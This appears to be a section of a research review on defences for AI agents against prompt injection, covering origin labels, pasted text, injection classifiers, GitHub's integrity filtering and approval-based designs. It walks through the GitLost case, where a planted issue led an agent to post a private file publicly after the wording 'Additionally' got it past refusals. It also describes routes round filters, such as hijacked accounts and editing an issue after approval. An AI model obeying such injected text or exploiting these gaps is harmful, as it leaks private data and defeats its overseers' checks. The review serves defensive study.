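Automatic labeling usually treats the user's messages as trustworthy. FIDES does this by default, though a developer can choose another label. Zhang and colleagues classify everything the user types as permitted. If the user pastes in a stranger's words, the initial label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that Willison raised this problem years before these systems existed.

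In the bookkeeper's invoice example, if the agent fetches the email itself, FIDES labels the text as untrusted and refuses the payment. If the bookkeeper copies the same text into the prompt, it arrives as part of a trusted message, so the context stays trusted and the check lets the payment through. By deliberately admitting the content, the bookkeeper has removed the protection the software would have provided.

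An attachment needn't cause this problem, because the application can identify which text came from the file. *Render Before Reading* treats a user-supplied document as untrusted and turns it into an image, as it does with text from tools. An application can do the same for pasted text only if it records the paste.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested whether models can tell pasted text from the user's own words without origin labels. They created 300 requests in which a user asks for an edit, pastes some text and adds a casual remark on the next line, such as "I barely slept last night". The model should edit the pasted text and leave out the remark. All 20 models sometimes included it, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32%.

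An extra blank line didn't stop the models from mistaking the user's words for pasted text. Markers around the pasted text reduced the error rate to 2% for Opus 4.8 and 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero. The test had no attacker, and the error was the reverse of prompt injection, but the experiment still shows that a model can't reliably work out who wrote which part of a message.

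Some products have started to mark pasted text. Panthi and colleagues report that since September 2026, Claude Code's chat box in VS Code has marked any paste with more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. A third of their 300 examples were too short to be marked. The grey line on the invoice would also be too short if the bookkeeper pasted it alone. If a user writes a request in another program and pastes all of it, the mark covers the user's own words as well as other people's.

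A mark also needs software that acts on it. Claude Code's mark is a form of spotlighting that helps the model tell pasted text from typed text. A system like FIDES could use the same record to lower the context's label, but it would then refuse many payments whose details the bookkeeper had pasted in on purpose.

To measure directly how much a paste helps an attacker when the model's training is the only defence, researchers could put the same injection in a user's message and in a tool result, keeping the task and model the same. The closest studies differ in more than the injection's position.

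*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) tested customised versions of ChatGPT. Instructions in the user's message succeeded between 31% and 76% of the time, depending on the technique, while instructions in outside content succeeded 92% of the time. This is weak evidence that pasting is safer than letting the agent fetch a page, because the two groups of attacks apparently used different texts. The user was also the attacker in the first group, and the customised versions had instructions to resist misuse by their users.

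*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) compared attacks on website chatbots that reached the model under different roles. Attacks in the user's role worked less often than those in the developer's role or the chatbot's own. Higher-ranked text therefore carried more weight, as it should under the instruction hierarchy. By that logic, an injection should gain authority when a user pastes it, because it moves up from the rank of a tool result to that of a user message. Neither study measures the size of that gain.

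### Classifiers that judge what text says

A prompt injection classifier estimates whether a passage contains an attack. Unlike an origin label, it is meant to distinguish a hostile invoice from a harmless one by the same supplier. It can therefore let an agent act freely on text it classifies as safe, but it will sometimes misclassify text.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors with 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair consisted of a page containing an injection and the same page without it. Most of the injections came from real websites that an AI browsing agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages, depending on the format. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages a day would raise about seven false alarms a day.

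The team, which includes researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, also trained a much smaller model for this one job. It wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages and was more accurate overall. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on other pages.

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, even the small model would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every real injection it encountered. The true ratio may be lower, because their count is a lower bound and an agent may visit riskier pages than average.

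Some of the models also recognised an injection when Chen and colleagues asked them to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. A developer who uses a model to detect injections therefore has to run that check separately from the task and block the page when it finds one.

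## Systems that combine origin labels with human approval

An origin label can record that an outsider wrote an invoice, but not that the bookkeeper has checked it and wants the agent to act on it. Some systems therefore follow a rule based on origin and let a person make exceptions. On GitHub, a person can make the exception before the agent reads the content. In a Microsoft design from 2026, the agent asks a person only when it is about to do something the rule forbids.

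### GitHub's five levels of trust

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, lets software teams give routine jobs to an AI agent. The agent might sort new *issues*, the bug reports and requests that people post in a project's GitHub repository. Strangers can usually post issues in a public repository, so an attacker can write text that the agent may read.

GitHub's *integrity filtering* limits what the agent reads according to who wrote it and whether the team has accepted it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, describes five levels:

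| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the team has accepted into the project's main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the team has blocked |

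The team sets a minimum level for each workflow. When the agent asks for a list of issues, a gateway between the agent and GitHub checks each one and removes any below the minimum. A hostile issue that the gateway has removed can't affect the model, however well the attacker wrote it.

This is close to Biba's strict rule against reading untrusted data, whereas FIDES follows the milder version.

If a team sets no minimum level, GitHub applies "approved" to public repositories and no filter to private ones. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), the levels replaced a simpler setting called "lockdown" on 19 March.

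### Letting one stranger's issue through

Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes when it opens a large file. The stranger has no history in the project, so the issue starts at "none". The agent that sorts issues only receives those at "approved" or above, so it never receives this one.

A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the report and finds it genuine. The team has listed "safe-for-agent" as an approval label, so the maintainer attaches that label to the issue. The next time the agent requests issues, the gateway raises this one to "approved" and lets it through.

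The gateway works out each item's level by applying the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the team has blocked the author, the item is always removed.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level drops to "none".
3. If the author is on the team's list of trusted users, the item counts as at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, it also counts as at least "approved".
5. Otherwise, the item keeps the level it started with.

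If one maintainer approves the crash report and another attaches a refusal label, the agent doesn't see the report. A team can also let maintainers approve an item with a thumbs-up or reject it with a thumbs-down, and a rejection again overrides an approval.

This changes what the person has to do. In VS Code's response approval, the agent couldn't use a fetched page until the developer had decided whether to allow it, so a developer who wanted the task finished had a reason to decide quickly. On GitHub, the agent carries on with the issues it can see, and a stranger's text stays out if the maintainers are too busy to review it. Maintainers only have to judge the outside reports they want the agent to handle, which should also slow habituation.

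Judging those reports is no easier than before, because the maintainer still has to recognise an attack in ordinary-looking text, which the participants in the README experiment couldn't do. An issue can also contain hidden HTML comments, so unless the software strips them out, a maintainer could approve text they have never seen.

Merging a change is also an exception, and a stronger one. If a maintainer merges a stranger's edit to a README without noticing an instruction in it, the instruction gets the highest level.

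### Who can approve, and what happens after an edit

GitHub Next says maintainers add approval labels, but the documented rule checks only whether an item has the label, not who added it. For a thumbs-up, GitHub also checks who gave it. A team therefore has to control which people and programs can add its approval labels. One of GitHub Next's examples is "triaged", a label that some projects may already use for routine sorting or let a bot add. In such a project, an issue could reach the agent even though no one had considered whether it was safe.

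Some exceptions cover much more than one issue. Adding a contractor to the list of trusted users lets through everything posted from the contractor's account, including anything an attacker posts from it. An organisation can also define approval labels centrally for all its workflows, which saves work but means that a badly chosen label affects every workflow.

The author of a GitHub issue can edit it after posting, and an approved issue probably keeps its approval label when it is edited. GitHub's documentation doesn't tie the label to a particular version of the text or mention removing it after an edit. If so, a stranger could report a real crash, wait for the label and then add an instruction. This is an inference from the documentation, not the result of a test.

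A team could close this gap by having software remove the label whenever the text changes. Or the gateway could store a fingerprint of the approved text and let through only that version. Dongol's email monitor similarly lets the agent send only the exact reply the user approved. Merged changes already have this protection, because nobody can alter a commit, GitHub's record of a change, without creating a different one.

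GitHub logs every item the gateway removes, along with its author, the author's relationship to the project, the tool the agent was using and the reason for the removal. This helps a team find out whether its minimum is too strict. To investigate a successful attack, however, the team would need to know what the agent read and who had approved it. An issue's history shows who added a label, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "log everything" among the design principles, so other records may contain the remaining information.

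### What the filter keeps out

Most of what the filter removes may be harmless. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), an automated report on workflows in one of its own projects, counted 439 removals in the week to 1 April, all on the last two days (174 on one and 265 on the other).

Two workflows for sorting issues accounted for 72% of the removals. They kept requesting the same issues from community members, and the gateway removed them each time. Two of these issues came up in nearly every run of one workflow. The total of 439 therefore counts some issues more than once. It is also not a count of attacks because, according to the report, the removed issues came from ordinary people.

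It recommends that maintainers approve or close the two recurring issues. It also suggests lowering the threshold for well-formed issues or approving some automatically if they meet quality criteria. Those changes would reduce the maintainers' work, but an attacker can also write a well-formed issue.

Some jobs require a lower minimum than the default. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance lowers it to "unapproved" so that the agent can read reports from outside contributors. A team that wants an agent to sort these reports has to either let the agent read unapproved text or have a person read each report first, which is the work the agent was supposed to spare them.

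### Hijacked accounts

Integrity filtering relies on the maintainers' accounts being secure. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over one, the gateway will rate the attacker's comments as "approved". GitHub Next expects other safeguards to limit the damage, including a network firewall and restrictions on what the agent can publish.

In July, GitHub (2026) responded to a series of attacks in which criminals used stolen credentials to add malicious automated jobs to projects. GitHub now holds jobs that look malicious until a collaborator approves them in a logged-in web session, so a stolen access token isn't enough to approve one. Collaborators see a request only when software has found something suspicious, as with a browser's phishing warning.

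The hold applies only to public repositories. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens to extract secrets from private repositories. Integrity filtering is also weak there, because it is off by default and rates all content in private repositories as "approved" even when turned on.

A team that discovers a hijacked account can block it, but the block doesn't cover the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts. GitHub applies a minimum level to what those steps read without checking the list of blocked users, so text from a collaborator's hijacked account could still reach the setup steps.

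### GitLost

GitHub Next also warns that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories. The software records which data is private but doesn't yet restrict where the agent sends it. On 6 July 2026, the AI security company Noma Security published a demonstration of such a leak, which it called GitLost.

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

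Levi's team posted an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting. One item asked what a README file in a private repository contained. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi tried several wordings and found that adding "Additionally" led the model to answer instead of refusing. Levi gives no success rate.

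mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the settings and the agent's reply. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the best current models, and the private file contained only a line of test text.

The compiled workflow included a filter, but the published files don't show how strict it was, because the software sets the minimum integrity level at run time. If the level was the default, "approved", the gateway should have removed a stranger's issue from anything the agent fetched. But if the researchers posted the issue from the account that owned the repository, the gateway would have rated it "approved". The workflow may also have put the issue's text directly into the prompt, bypassing the gateway, which checks only what the agent's tools return.

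The test therefore doesn't show that a real stranger could have got past the default filter, even though Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait. It does confirm the limit that GitHub Next describes. The workflow could only post a comment, but the comment's text was unrestricted, so once the request was in the context, nothing stopped private text from being posted publicly.

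Several developers objected that the researchers had created the problem by giving the agent a token that covered private repositories, against GitHub's advice. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* also puts much of the blame on excessive permissions. This is a fair description of the test, but some real organisations have probably also used one broad token because it is more convenient than many narrow ones. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to publish.

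Noma told GitHub about the vulnerability before publishing, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma recommended narrower permissions and limits on what an agent can post publicly. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub didn't answer a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added the documentation warning that Noma had proposed. Kiteworks, which sells a competing approach to the problem, later wrote in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub had updated the documentation, but that Noma thought the design flaw remained.

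### Asking only when a rule would be broken

A rule about private data would have caught this leak. In the system built by Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft, an agent may send data without asking the user only if every recipient is allowed to read it or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. An agent that had read a stranger's issue and was about to post a private file publicly would meet neither condition, so the software would ask the user whether to publish the file. That is far easier to decide than whether an issue is safe to read.

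Prudentia, a system built on FIDES, tells the agent which data is untrusted and which actions are restricted, so that the agent can plan around the rules. If the agent can do the job without opening an untrusted email, it leaves the email closed and needs no permission. If it has to open the email, it can ask the user to endorse the text first, or read it and ask later for approval of each restricted action.

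Kolluri and colleagues measured how often agents would have to ask on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They compared Prudentia with an agent that asks before every consequential action, as GitHub Copilot does, with the same agent plus label checks, and with FIDES. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Requests to the user | Tasks finished without a person |
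|---|---:|---:|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label rule would be broken | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The request counts cover only tasks that the agent completed. With o4-mini, a newer model, Prudentia needed 19.2 requests, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) when the user could approve as many requests as necessary.

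Label rules look less restrictive in these results than in earlier tests. Those tests counted a task as failed if a rule blocked it, but compared the result with an undefended agent that never had to ask anyone for approval. Most products do make their agents ask, and compared with those agents, label rules let more work finish without human involvement.

On WASP, the test set for web browsing, Prudentia made no approval requests and no attack succeeded. Against the ordinary agent, attacks succeeded between 15% and 61% of the time, depending on the model and the website, and that agent would have needed one to four approvals per task. But the tasks were only to upvote a post or comment on one, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that depend on outside text, such as paying an invoice.

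The software applies the rule, so an injected instruction can't persuade the agent to skip the request for approval. Agents can skip some other approval steps. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature that holds changes to issues for review when the agent is less confident in them, and called these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can still apply its changes directly.

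The Microsoft experiment had no human participants, so it measured how often the agent would interrupt but not how well anyone would judge the interruptions.

The requests in the AgentDojo table also came from runs without attacks, so every one was a false alarm. At 17 requests per 97 tasks, a user would see about 175 harmless requests in 1,000 tasks. If one of those tasks contained an attack that broke a rule, the user would have to spot one dangerous request among about 176. That is better than the agent that always asks, where it would be one among nearly 500, but people could still get used to clicking "approve".

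Fewer approval requests also mean fewer chances to catch ordinary mistakes. If the user asks the agent to send a report to Ana and it picks the wrong Ana from the address book, the mistake involves no untrusted text and breaks no rule. Kolluri and colleagues accept that label rules can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, and that a company may want a person to confirm some actions for other reasons.

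### The designs side by side

In the comparison below, "automatic labels" means a system like FIDES that limits what an agent can do after it reads outside text. The combination adds a person who can endorse content or approve an action that the system would otherwise block. **M** marks a result measured on AI agents, **S** marks evidence from a similar situation, and **R** marks reasoning from how the design works.

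| Situation | User gate | Automatic labels | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited email | Stays out unless the user admits it, alone or with the whole inbox (R) | The agent can read it but can't take restricted actions because of it (M) | Same limits as automatic labels (M), until a person makes an exception (R) |
| Lure the user attaches | Many users let it in (S) | Restricted actions stay blocked if the application labels attachments as outside content (R) | The user gets a second chance to refuse when the agent proposes an action (R) |
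| Hidden text | Users usually miss it (S) | The label applies whether or not anyone can see the text (R) | The limits hold unless the user endorses the whole document (R) |
| Pasted text | The user can read it first, but may miss an addition (R) | It usually counts as the user's own words, so the rules allow it (R) | The same gap, unless the application records the paste (R) |
| Compromised trusted source | The user is likely to accept a familiar sender (R) | The label is wrong, so the rules allow the action (R) | No rule is broken, so the user gets no request (R) |
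| Task that needs open web search | Slow, because the user has to choose or review the pages (R) | The agent can search but often can't finish the task (S) | More tasks finish, at the cost of some requests (S) |

The evidence is strongest for text the user didn't choose, because the standard test sets plant attacks in emails and web pages that the agent reads on its own. Nobody has measured the combination of origin labels and human approval with real users and content they chose themselves.

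Combining origin labels with human approval can do worse than asking a person to approve every action when a harmful action breaks no rule, as can happen with pasted text, an ordinary mistake or a compromised source. For example, if an attacker takes over a supplier's account that is on the trusted list, the agent can pay a false invoice without consulting the bookkeeper. A product that confirms every payment would at least show the bookkeeper the new bank account number. A company could keep that confirmation for payments to bank accounts it has never used before, whatever the label on the invoice.

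With a lure, the result depends on what the user approves. Suppose the bookkeeper attaches a hostile invoice and the application labels it as outside content. When the agent tries to pay, the software shows the amount and account and asks for permission, so the bookkeeper can compare the account with the supplier's usual one. If the bookkeeper had instead endorsed the whole invoice at the start, the payment would go through without the software asking.
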